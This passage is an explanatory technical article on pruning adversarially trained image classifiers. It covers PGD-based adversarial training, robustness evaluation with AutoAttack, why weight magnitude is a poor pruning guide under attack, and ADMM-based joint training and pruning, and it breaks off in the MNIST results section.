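# Pruning adversarially trained neural networks with a robust objective

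## Adversarial training, pruning and the problem of combining them

Adversarial pruning is a family of methods that make a neural network smaller while keeping its resistance to deliberately manipulated inputs. It combines two older techniques. Adversarial training teaches an image classifier to classify images correctly even after an attacker has slightly altered them. Pruning removes part of a network so that it needs less memory and computation. Engineers would like to use both in phones, cars and other devices with modest hardware, where a fooled classifier can do real damage. The two are hard to combine because adversarial training works best in large networks, and pruning makes them smaller. Most adversarial pruning methods therefore use the loss on attacked images to choose which parts of the network to remove.

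### Adversarial examples and how attackers find them

An image classifier takes an image x, stored as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, scores each possible class, and outputs the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that the model misclassifies it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define this formally for an image x that the classifier correctly assigns to class c. Given a distance measure between images and a fixed budget ε, an adversarial example for x is any valid image z within distance ε of x whose highest-scoring class is not c.

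Work on adversarial pruning mostly measures distance with the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single number in the image. A budget of ε = 8/255 lets an attacker change every colour value of every pixel by up to 8 of 255 steps, about 3 per cent of the full range. *HYDRA* (Sehwag, Wang and colleagues, 2020), a pruning method that recurs throughout this literature, used 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, two collections of small images, and 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. Later papers have mostly used the same budgets.

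Finding an adversarial example is an optimisation problem: raise the network's loss as far as the budget allows. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the network, with weights θ, gives less probability to the correct label y. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

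For each pixel value, the gradient gives the direction in which a small change raises the loss. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient and moves each value by a fixed step α in that direction. The projection Π then limits each value's total change from the original image to at most ε. The attack usually starts from a random point within this limit. "PGD-10" means ten such steps, and the usual step size on CIFAR-10 is 2/255. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size ε.

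Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the main reason for trusting PGD. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of a few images. The end points were far apart, but their losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that gradient-based attacks will rarely do much better than PGD, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand other gradient-based attacks.

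### Adversarial training

Once the attack is an optimisation problem, so is the defence. Mądry and colleagues wrote the two as a single min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximisation looks for the perturbation δ that raises the loss most on each image. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to lower the loss in this worst case. The quantity in the brackets, averaged over the training images, is the robust loss. Each training step runs PGD on a batch of images and then updates the weights on the perturbed batch as it would on ordinary data. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions by showing that the gradient at the inner maximum gives a direction that lowers the robust loss. Neural networks don't meet the theorem's conditions, and PGD finds only approximate maxima,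 but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in Mądry and colleagues' experiments.

According to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, a training iteration with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy, the share of unperturbed test images that the network classifies correctly. The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2 per cent after ordinary training and 87.3 per cent after adversarial training.

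Two variants of the robust loss are common in pruning papers. One is TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). The paper splits the error under attack into the ordinary error and a boundary error, which comes from images that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. Reducing one can increase the other. Suppose a line is divided into intervals of length ε, with opposite labels on neighbouring intervals. A classifier that follows the labels exactly makes no ordinary errors, but an attacker can push every point across a boundary, so its error under attack is 100 per cent. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. TRADES therefore trains on the usual loss for the clean image plus a term, weighted by λ, for how far the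 network's output probabilities move when an attacker perturbs that image.

MART is based on the observation that an image the network already misclassifies has no adversarial example in the strict sense. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) retrained an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, leaving unperturbed the 13 per cent of training images it had misclassified. Its robustness dropped sharply, whereas leaving an equally large set of correctly classified images unperturbed had only a slight effect. MART therefore trains on the perturbed images and adds a stability term like that of TRADES, giving this term more weight when the network assigns the correct class a low probability.

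### Measuring robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a specified attack with a specified perturbation budget ε. It varies considerably with the attack. At the same ε, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1 per cent against FGSM, 50.0 per cent against seven-step PGD and 45.8 per cent against twenty-step PGD.

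Even long runs of PGD can flatter a network. Croce and Hein traced this to the fixed step size and to the usual cross-entropy loss. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero and the attack has nothing to follow. Dividing all the class scores by a constant changes none of the network's decisions, yet on one published defence it was enough to turn a failing PGD attack into an effective one. Their remedy is AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that need no tuning by the user:

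- APGD-CE, a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls.
- Targeted APGD-DLR, the same procedure with a loss built from ratios of score differences, so that rescaling the scores has no effect. It tries nine wrong classes in turn.
- Targeted FAB, which looks for the smallest change that carries the image into another class, again for nine classes.
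- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and works only by querying the network, up to 5,000 times per image.

AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if all four of its attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 models. AutoAttack is now usually used to report robust accuracy, while PGD is still the main attack used for training and quick checks.

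Experiments use only a few datasets. CIFAR-10 contains small colour pictures in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. SVHN contains photographs of house-number digits, some much more common than others. ImageNet has larger photographs and many more classes, and training on it takes so much computation that papers often take shortcuts. *Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2024), which introduced the method HARP, used a less computationally demanding form of adversarial training on ImageNet and shortened fine-tuning from 100 passes over the data to 25. Some early papers also use MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a much larger perturbation budget of 0.3.

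The usual networks are convolutional, which means they slide small learned filters across the image. VGG-16 is a plain chain of layers. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 add shortcut connections that skip over layers, and WideResNet-28-4 is a 28-layer relative with more filters per layer. Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *S2AP*, used all of these and a small vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They pruned the transformer to at most 60 per cent sparsity and the convolutional networks to at most 99 per cent. Most of what the field knows about extreme sparsity therefore comes from convolutional networks on small images.

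### Pruning as a search for a mask

A pruning method has to decide which of a network's p weights to keep. It records the decision in a mask m, a list of zeros and ones with one entry per weight, and multiplies weights and mask entry by entry (the symbol is ⊙). A zero removes the weight. Sparsity is the fraction removed: at 99 per cent, one weight in a hundred survives, and at 99.9 per cent, one in a thousand. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Pruning*, a survey and benchmark of the field, write ordinary pruning as the search for the mask with the lowest loss among all masks with at most k ones:

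$$\min_{\|m\|_0 \le k}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta \odot m,\, x_i,\, y_i)$$

Here ‖m‖₀ counts the ones in the mask, and k equals p times one minus the sparsity.

Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a real network. WideResNet-28-4 has about six million weights, and the number of ways to keep 60,000 of them has more than 100,000 digits. Judging each weight separately doesn't work either, because the value of one weight depends on which others remain. For example, a network may be able to lose either of two weights but not both. Gradient descent doesn't apply directly, since each mask entry must be either 0 or 1. Every practical method therefore replaces the search with something easier. The simplest is magnitude pruning, which removes the weights with the smallest absolute values. It works well for ordinary networks but much less well for adversarially trained ones at high sparsity.

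The usual pruning procedure goes back to *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (2015) by Song Han and colleagues. They trained a large network to learn which connections matter, removed every connection whose weight fell below a threshold, and retrained the rest. Skipping the retraining reduced accuracy considerably. The three stages are now called pretraining, pruning and fine-tuning. Some methods repeat the last two to reach the target sparsity in rounds, but comparisons collected in the survey show little difference between this and pruning all at once. Zhao and Wressnegger point out that a staged procedure can use any improvement in adversarial training directly in its first and last stages.

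### The joint problem

For adversarial pruning, Piras and colleagues keep the limit on the mask and put the worst-case loss in place of the ordinary one:

$$\min_{\|m\|_0 \le k}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta \odot m,\, x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i)$$

This nests one hard problem inside another. A perturbation that fools the full network may not fool the masked one, and the masked network may be vulnerable to perturbations that the full network resists. A method that solves the problem as written therefore has to compute new attacks each time the mask changes, which adds a lot of computation to a search that is already large.

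The formula also omits fine-tuning. In methods such as HYDRA, θ stands for the pretrained weights, which stay fixed during the search for a mask and change when the pruned network is fine-tuned afterwards. The mask that does best before fine-tuning may not do best after it, so the robust loss during pruning is a proxy for the finished network's robustness, and how good a proxy it is must be tested by experiment. A convenient measure of success is retention, the pruned network's robust accuracy divided by that of the dense network it came from. If the dense network scores 50 per cent and the pruned one 45 per cent under the same attack, retention is 90 per cent.

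### Why the two aims conflict

The basic reason robust classification takes more capacity than ordinary classification is geometric. Suppose a straight line separates two classes of points, and a small square around each point marks everything within an attacker's reach. The line may cut through many of the squares, and a boundary that avoids them all has to bend around them. Mądry and colleagues gave this explanation, and their experiments on MNIST supported it. When they trained very small networks against PGD, the networks ended up giving the same answer to every image, although the same architectures learned the task easily from clean data.

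Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019) measured the effect in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?* Their smallest MNIST network scored 98.25 per cent on clean images after ordinary training. After adversarial training it scored 11.35 per cent with or without an attack, the same as always predicting "1". An adversarially trained version four times as wide reached 98.15 per cent on clean images and 91.38 per cent under PGD. On CIFAR-10 the decline was smaller, but narrowing still hurt adversarially trained networks more. Reducing a ResNet-18 to one-sixteenth of its width lowered clean accuracy by about 11 points under ordinary training. Under adversarial training it lowered clean accuracy by 26 points and robust accuracy by 15.

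Larger networks continue to gain robustness well beyond the sizes used in pruning papers. Bartoldson and colleagues trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights, and their best model reached 74 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a record in 2024. It also needed 300 million synthetic training images, so the result was not due to size alone. Their fitted curves level off near 90 per cent, which is about human accuracy, because some perturbations within the 8/255 budget change an image so much that its original label no longer fits. The dense CIFAR-10 networks in the survey's benchmark have only 40 to 50 per cent robust accuracy before pruning.

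Ye and colleagues plotted the distribution of weights in VGG-16 at full, half and quarter size, after ordinary and after adversarial training. At each size, the adversarially trained network had fewer weights at zero. They concluded that an adversarially trained network is probably harder to prune, and that pruning first and adversarially training afterwards would not work. The first conclusion is reasonable, though a histogram shows only how large the weights are and little about how much each one matters. The second is too strong, since several later methods find a sparse network first and then train it.

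Pruning a large network can produce a robust small one even when adversarially training the small network from scratch fails. The collapsed MNIST network is the best example. When Ye and colleagues started from the network four times as wide and pruned it to the smallest size during adversarial training, it scored 96.22 per cent on clean images and 89.41 per cent under PGD. The small architecture could represent a robust classifier, but training from scratch had failed to find it. Some of the capacity that adversarial training seems to require is therefore needed only during training, which is why pruning can succeed.

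The aims of pruning and adversarial training conflict at high sparsity, but it is doubtful whether they do at low sparsity. Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner (2023), in *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness*, reviewed the evidence and found it contradictory. In one early experiment, a PGD-trained WideResNet with less than half its weights removed was slightly more accurate and more robust than the original. A plausible reason is that adversarial training overfits badly, and a smaller network has less capacity to memorise its training images. Other studies reported that pruning without adversarial training makes networks more robust, but the two with the most favourable results did not test against PGD, so they are weak evidence here.

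### When methods prune, and how they choose

Piras and colleagues surveyed more than 50 papers and found 26 distinct adversarial pruning methods. They sort these methods by when they prune and how they choose what to remove.

Fifteen of the 26 prune after training, following the three-stage procedure with a robust loss instead of the ordinary one. Six prune before the main training run. These build on the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large, freshly initialised network contains a small subnetwork that can match the full one when trained alone. They look for such a subnetwork in a short preliminary run, then usually train it adversarially from its starting weights. The other five prune during training, learning the mask and weights together in a single run. They often restore weights they removed earlier and remove others to keep the sparsity on target.

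Unstructured pruning removes individual weights anywhere in the network, while structured pruning removes whole filters or channels and leaves a smaller dense network that ordinary hardware can run faster. Eight of the 26 methods can do either. A method must also set the layer-wise sparsity, the fraction it removes from each layer, which may be uniform or differ between layers. The criterion is the rule that ranks the candidates for removal. In the table, ADMM stands for the alternating direction method of multipliers, which solves a constrained problem by alternating between two simpler steps.

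| Criterion | How it picks what to remove | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest magnitude | Removes the weights closest to zero | 7 |
| Solver, then magnitude | Trains on the robust loss under a sparsity constraint, usually with ADMM, then removes the smallest weights | 4 |
| Regularisation, then magnitude | Shrinks the weights during robust training, then removes the smallest | 2 |
| Lowest importance score | Scores each weight or filter by its contribution to robustness and removes the lowest | 11 |
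| Other | Uses gradient size, or samples the weights from a learned probability distribution | 2 |

Methods that prune at the same stage tend to use the same criterion, though they don't have to. Five of the six methods that prune before training rely on plain weight magnitude and focus on finding a good subnetwork. Nine of the fifteen that prune after training, including HYDRA and HARP, use importance scores.

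## Why weight magnitude is a poor guide to robustness

Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero, on the argument that this changes a neuron's weighted sum least if the inputs are all of roughly similar size. Setting a weight wᵢ to zero changes the sum by wᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ is the input that the weight multiplies. Magnitude pruning needs no data or gradients, so it takes less computation than older methods, which used second derivatives of the loss to estimate how much each removal would increase the loss.

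Magnitude pruning works very well on ordinary networks. In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, it reduced the ImageNet classifier AlexNet from 61 million weights to 6.7 million, and VGG-16 from 138 million to 10.3 million, with no loss of accuracy. Researchers still use it on robust networks. For example, *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) combined plain magnitude pruning with adversarial training.

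### First results on adversarially trained networks

In *Towards Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2019) were among the first to apply magnitude pruning to adversarially trained networks. They trained a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 against PGD at ε = 8/255, then removed weights in 40 small steps, with five passes over the training data after each step. They compared adversarial fine-tuning with fine-tuning on clean images and with no fine-tuning. Before pruning, the network had a robust accuracy of 43.3 per cent under ten-step PGD.

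| Fine-tuning | 50% sparsity | 75% sparsity | 90% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 28.4 | 10.0 |
| On clean images | 31.8 | 32.9 | 22.9 |
| Adversarial | 41.4 | 40.8 | 39.8 |

After magnitude pruning removed 90 per cent of its weights, a VGG-16 with adversarial fine-tuning kept 92 per cent of its robust accuracy, and its clean accuracy fell only from 81.6 to 78.4 per cent. A WideResNet-28-5 did about as well. Much of this performance came from the fine-tuning. Without any, the VGG-16's accuracy fell to 10 per cent, the same as guessing among ten classes. Fine-tuning on clean images raised clean accuracy to 86.1 per cent, higher than in the dense network, but robust accuracy fell by almost half. At 90 per cent sparsity, enough weights remain for adversarial fine-tuning to make up for a mediocre choice of which ones to keep.

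### Losses at higher sparsity

A year later, Sehwag and colleagues used magnitude pruning as the baseline for HYDRA, at up to 99 per cent sparsity. They removed the same fraction of weights from every layer in a single step, then fine-tuned adversarially. The table gives robust accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts, at ε = 8/255, or 4/255 for ImageNet. The dense VGG-16 is more robust here than in the 2019 experiments, partly because it was trained on 500,000 additional images.

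| Network and dataset | Dense | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 51.9 | 47.7 | 45.2 | 34.1 |
| WideResNet-28-4, CIFAR-10 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 48.8 | 36.1 |
| VGG-16, SVHN | 53.5 | 51.5 | 50.4 | 29.0 |
| WideResNet-28-4, SVHN | 60.1 | 59.4 | 53.4 | 45.3 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 32.0 | – | 19.6 | 9.8 |

After magnitude pruning, an adversarially trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 keeps 92 per cent of its robust accuracy at 90 per cent sparsity, 87 per cent at 95 and 66 per cent at 99. On ImageNet, retention is only 31 per cent at the highest sparsity. Ordinary networks lose much less. When Sehwag and colleagues trained, pruned and fine-tuned the same VGG-16 without any attacks, it kept 91 per cent of its clean accuracy at 99 per cent sparsity, falling from 95.1 to 86.1 per cent.

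Some of this loss would occur however the weights were chosen, because robust classification needs more capacity. Changing only the mask at a fixed sparsity isolates the effect of the choice. HYDRA, which learns its mask from the robust loss, started from the same dense VGG-16 and reached 41.7 per cent at 99 per cent sparsity, recovering 7.6 of the 17.8 points that magnitude pruning lost. At 90 per cent sparsity, its gain over magnitude pruning was only 1.8 points.

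HYDRA also improves clean accuracy. On the normally trained VGG-16 at 99 per cent sparsity, it raised clean accuracy from 86.1 to 90.4 per cent, recovering nearly half of what magnitude pruning had lost. Magnitude is therefore only a rough guide to clean accuracy too at this sparsity, though relying on it loses more accuracy in an adversarially trained network.

Pruning in rounds doesn't solve the problem. When Sehwag and colleagues used magnitude pruning in 20 steps on ImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 19.6 to 19.9 per cent at 95 per cent sparsity, but fell from 9.8 to 8.4 per cent at 99 per cent sparsity. Removing the same fraction of weights from every layer is a separate disadvantage, which better layer-wise sparsities can reduce.

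Pruning can also greatly reduce robustness without reducing clean accuracy. Merkle, Samsinger and Schöttle (2021), in *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries*, took a ResNet-18 with ordinary training on a ten-class photograph dataset and repeatedly removed the smaller half of its weights, retraining after each cut. At one-sixteenth of the original size, clean accuracy was 86.0 per cent, slightly above the dense network's 85.6, but accuracy under PGD at the very small budget of 1/255 had fallen from 34.8 to 15.8 per cent. Removing the same number of weights at random gave 86.2 per cent clean accuracy, so at this sparsity clean accuracy hardly depended on which weights were left. Retraining on clean images probably caused part of the drop in robustness, as it did in the 2019 experiments.

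### The worst case in a linear classifier

A linear classifier is simple enough to show exactly why this can happen. It multiplies each input feature xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds up the products, and predicts the class y = +1 if the sum w·x is positive and y = −1 if it is negative. The margin, y w·x, is positive when the prediction is correct. An attacker may add a perturbation δ that changes each feature by at most ε, which gives a new margin:

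$$y\,w\cdot(x+\delta) = y\,w\cdot x + \sum_i y\,w_i\,\delta_i$$

Each δᵢ appears in only one term of the sum, so the attacker can choose them one at a time. The term y wᵢδᵢ is lowest when δᵢ has size ε and the sign that works against the correct label, δᵢ = −ε y sign(wᵢ). Its value is then −ε|wᵢ|. Adding up these losses gives the worst-case margin:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} y\,w\cdot(x+\delta) = y\,w\cdot x - \varepsilon\|w\|_1$$

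Here ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived this expression for logistic regression, where the one-step FGSM attack finds the exact worst case. The contribution of a single weight can be written in two ways:

$$y\,w_i\,x_i - \varepsilon|w_i| = |w_i|\left(y\,\operatorname{sign}(w_i)\,x_i - \varepsilon\right)$$

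The bracket on the right determines whether the weight helps or hurts under attack, and it doesn't depend on the weight's size. It compares how strongly the feature points towards the correct label with ε. If the feature's value in that direction is smaller than ε, the attacker can reverse its effect, and a larger weight makes the damage worse. Magnitude pruning uses the factor |wᵢ| and leaves out the bracket.

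Suppose ε = 0.03 and the correct label is y = 1. A large weight is applied to a faint feature, and a small weight is applied to a strong one.

| | Large weight | Small weight |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 8 | 0.5 |
| Feature value | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| Contribution on the clean input | +0.16 | +0.15 |
| Loss under attack, ε times the weight | 0.24 | 0.015 |
| Contribution under attack | −0.08 | +0.135 |

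If only one of the two weights can stay, magnitude pruning keeps the weight of 8, and a criterion based on the clean loss narrowly favors it too. The resulting classifier is right on the clean input but wrong under attack. A criterion based on the robust loss keeps the weight of 0.5, and the resulting classifier is right in both cases. Removing the large weight more than doubles the worst-case margin, which is 0.055 with both weights in place.

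The example uses a single input, but a similar threshold applies across a whole dataset. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives the rule of thumb that a feature helps against an attacker only if the average of y xᵢ is at least ε in absolute value. The paper constructs a task with one feature that matches the label 95 per cent of the time and many others that are each only weakly correlated with it. A classifier that averages the weak features is right more than 99 per cent of the time on clean inputs. An attacker who can shift each weak feature by twice its average y xᵢ can reverse all of these correlations, and accuracy drops below 1 per cent. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95 per cent with or without the attack.

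### What adversarial training does to the weights

The weight of 8 in the example would probably not have survived adversarial training. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018) showed in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* that one step of gradient descent on the worst-case loss changes each weight of a linear classifier in proportion to y xᵢ − ε sign(wᵢ). This is 0.02 − 0.03 = −0.01 for the large weight, which shrinks, and 0.3 − 0.03 = +0.27 for the small weight, which grows. Training on the clean input would have increased both. Chalasani and colleagues also proved that, under some assumptions about the features, weights on features weaker than ε shrink on average over a dataset, and they shrink faster the further the features fall below ε.

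Experiments with linear models support this. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels barely related to the label. Adversarial training at ε = 0.2 gave no weight to pixels whose correlation with the label was below a certain threshold, and the sum of absolute weights fell from 41.08 to 13.69. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) compared adversarial training with Lasso, a standard method that penalises the sum of absolute weights and so sets many of them to zero. The two produced extremely similar sparse solutions.

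In a linear model, adversarial training already prunes many of the weights, and the magnitudes of the rest are informative. The worked example shows how the criteria differ, but not how often they disagree in trained networks.

There are still reasons to expect some disagreement. As Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out, the penalty ε‖w‖₁ sits inside the loss, so its effect fades once the classifier is confident enough for the loss to flatten. Weights on faint features can therefore survive. Deep networks are also a different case. Chalasani and colleagues found that adversarially trained image networks base their decisions on fewer pixels, but concluded that this need not come from sparse weights. Ye and colleagues' histograms are consistent with that conclusion, since they showed fewer weights at zero after adversarial training.

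How far an attacker can move a weight's input also depends on the layer. In the first layer, every input can move by at most ε. In later layers, the inputs are the outputs of earlier units, and the same attack may move one of them a lot and another hardly at all, so two weights of equal size can pass on very different amounts of disturbance. Magnitude pruning includes no measure of robustness, as *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) also points out, so any information it has about attacks comes indirectly, from the training that set the weights.

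### Which weights trained networks keep

The most direct evidence from trained networks comes from the HYDRA paper, in which Sehwag and colleagues plotted histograms of the weights that magnitude pruning and HYDRA each kept in an adversarially trained VGG-16 at 99 per cent sparsity. Both methods removed the weights very close to zero, but HYDRA also removed some large weights that magnitude pruning kept, and kept a significant number of smaller ones instead. The linear example predicts this kind of exchange, although a histogram can't show whether HYDRA removed the large weights for the same reason.

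The agreement between the two masks is less impressive than it looks. HYDRA's scores start proportional to the weights, so its search begins at the magnitude mask and moves away over 20 passes through the data. High sparsity also guarantees that the masks mostly agree. This VGG-16 has 15.3 million weights, and at 99 per cent sparsity each method keeps 153,000. Even if the two sets had no weight in common, the masks would differ in only 306,000 places, 2 per cent of the total. Masks that mostly agree can therefore still produce networks whose robust accuracy differs by 7.6 points.

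For ordinary networks, *Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning* (2025) compared magnitude pruning with CHITA, a method that chooses weights by their estimated effect on the clean loss. The two methods treated a negligible share of weights differently, while random pruning differed from magnitude pruning much more. When the loss involves no attacks, magnitude can evidently be a good substitute for a criterion that needs more computation.

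Attacks seem to change which parts of a network matter. *Two is Better than One* (2025) compared importance scores in a simple convolutional network after training on clean images, on adversarial images and on both. The scores from clean and adversarial training differed significantly. Training on both gave scores closer to the clean ones, and some units that ranked high under clean training and under adversarial training ranked lower under the combination. The study tested one small network, and the ranking also changed with the formula used to compute the scores. A criterion that uses more information than magnitude can therefore still choose the wrong weights, so each criterion has to be judged by the robust accuracy of the networks it produces.

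## Joint adversarial training and pruning with ADMM

Magnitude pruning selects which weights to remove only after adversarial training has finished. The alternative is to make sparsity a constraint during training, so that the network adapts to losing weights while it learns to withstand attacks. Ye and colleagues did this with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), an optimisation method from the 1970s that had already worked well on ordinary networks. In *A Systematic DNN Weight Pruning Framework using Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2018) used it to cut AlexNet to 2.9 million weights, less than half as many as magnitude pruning had left, with no loss of accuracy.

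### From a sparsity limit to three repeated steps

Let R(θ) be the robust loss, θᵢ the weights of layer i, and Sᵢ the set of all weight arrays for that layer that are sparse enough. The problem is then:

$$\min_{\theta}\; R(\theta)\quad \text{subject to}\quad \theta_i \in S_i \;\text{ for every layer } i$$

Gradient descent can't solve this directly, because almost any step away from a sparse array makes the zero entries non-zero again. ADMM begins by rewriting the constraint as an indicator function gᵢ, which is 0 if its argument lies in Sᵢ and infinite otherwise. Adding gᵢ to the loss leaves the solution unchanged, but gᵢ has no useful gradient. ADMM therefore gives each layer a second copy of its weights, zᵢ, and applies the indicator to the copy:

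$$\min_{\theta,\,z}\; R(\theta) + \sum_i g_i(z_i)\quad \text{subject to}\quad \theta_i = z_i$$

Now the robust loss involves only θ and the sparsity limit involves only z. The remaining constraint, that the two copies agree, is much easier to relax. The augmented Lagrangian replaces it with two terms, a multiplier λᵢ for each difference between the copies and a quadratic penalty of strength ρ:

$$R(\theta) + \sum_i \left[\, g_i(z_i) + \lambda_i^{\top}(\theta_i - z_i) + \frac{\rho}{2}\|\theta_i - z_i\|_2^2 \,\right]$$

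Setting uᵢ = λᵢ/ρ and completing the square merges the two terms into one:

$$R(\theta) + \sum_i \left[\, g_i(z_i) + \frac{\rho}{2}\|\theta_i - z_i + u_i\|_2^2 - \frac{\rho}{2}\|u_i\|_2^2 \,\right]$$

The variable u is the scaled dual variable. Ye and colleagues' printed formulas mix the two conventions: their quadratic terms contain the scaled u, but their update adds ρ(θ − z), which is the rule for λ. With their ρ of 0.001, following the printed update literally would make u grow a thousand times too slowly. In the scaled convention, which Zhang and colleagues use throughout, each round of ADMM consists of these three steps:

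$$\theta^{k+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; R(\theta) + \frac{\rho}{2}\sum_i \|\theta_i - z_i^{k} + u_i^{k}\|_2^2$$

$$z_i^{k+1} = \Pi_{S_i}\left(\theta_i^{k+1} + u_i^{k}\right)$$

$$u_i^{k+1} = u_i^{k} + \theta_i^{k+1} - z_i^{k+1}$$

The first line is adversarial training with one extra gradient term, ρ(θ − z + u), which pulls each weight towards z − u. PGD computes new perturbations against the current weights on every batch. Perturbations made for a different network would be weaker. When Ye and colleagues attacked a pruned MNIST network with perturbations computed on dense networks, its accuracy was between 91.4 and 93.1 per cent, compared with 89.4 per cent under perturbations computed on the pruned network itself.

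The second line is a projection that finds the sparse array closest to θ + u. Projecting onto most non-convex sets is hard, but this projection is simple. Setting an entry to zero adds the square of that entry to the squared distance, so the closest sparse array keeps the entries with the largest magnitudes and sets the rest to zero.

The same reasoning applies to removing larger units. The weights of a convolutional layer form a four-dimensional array, indexed by filter n, input channel c, and row h and column w within the filter. The projection uses v = θᵢ + uᵢ to compute a score for each unit and keeps the units with the highest scores.

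| Unit removed | Score |
|---|---|
| Single weight | $v_{n,c,h,w}^2$ |
| Column (the same position in every filter of the layer) | $\sum_{n} v_{n,c,h,w}^2$ |
| Whole filter | $\sum_{c,h,w} v_{n,c,h,w}^2$ |

Only this step differs between the three kinds of pruning, so Ye and colleagues could compare them in one framework. Removing single weights preserved the most accuracy, and removing filters preserved the least.

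### One round by hand

Suppose a layer has four weights and pruning can keep only two of them. The training step has produced θ = (0.9, −0.4, 0.3, 0.1), and u is still zero.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ after the training step | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| z after the projection | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| u after the dual update | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| z − u, the next target for θ | 0.9 | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.1 |

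Weights 1 and 2 already equal their targets, so the quadratic term exerts no pull on them. Weight 3 now has a target of −0.3 instead of 0, which doubles the pull on it from 0.3ρ to 0.6ρ. The pull on weight 4 also doubles, from 0.1ρ to 0.2ρ. If weight 4 stays at 0.1 over the next two updates, its entry in u rises to 0.2 and then 0.3, and the pull rises to 0.3ρ and then 0.4ρ. The dual variable thus keeps adding to the pull on any weight that should be zero but isn't.

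How a weight responds to the pull depends on the robust loss. If weight 3 does little for robustness, the pull might shrink it to 0.05 in the next training step. Its entry in θ + u is then 0.05 + 0.3 = 0.35, still below the 0.4 of weight 2, so the projection leaves it out again. If shrinking weight 3 would raise the robust loss a lot, training may hold it at 0.3. Its entry is then 0.6, and the projection keeps it in place of weight 2. ADMM can therefore reverse an early choice and keep a small weight if the loss holds it away from zero for long enough.

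The strength of the pull, ρ, has to suit the network. According to Zhang and colleagues, if ρ is too small, training reaches a low loss but the weights don't become sparse, and ADMM may never converge. If ρ is too large, the weights become sparse but accuracy drops. Even with a good ρ, ADMM isn't guaranteed to find the best solution, because neither the loss nor the sparse set is convex. The result also depends on the starting point. Zhang and colleagues start from a trained network, with u at zero and z equal to the trained weights after magnitude pruning.

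In practice, ADMM stops before θ and z agree exactly, so the unwanted weights are small but not zero. The last step is to keep the entries of θ with the largest magnitudes, remove the rest and fine-tune what is left. In a small digit classifier, Zhang and colleagues found a clear gap between the weights that ADMM had pushed close to zero and the others, so it was easy to tell which to remove.

### Results on MNIST

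Ye and colleagues set ρ to 0.001, ran 30 rounds, and removed the same fraction of every layer, though later ADMM methods let the fraction vary. On MNIST they trained and tested with 40 steps of PGD, a step size of 0.01 and a budget of 0.3. On CIFAR-10 they used PGD-10 with the usual step size and budget. They gave each network a width w, which multiplies the number of filters in every layer, and pruned whole filters to reduce w. Pruning from width 4 to width 1 keeps a quarter of the filters but only about a sixteenth of the weights, because each remaining filter also loses three-quarters of its input channels.

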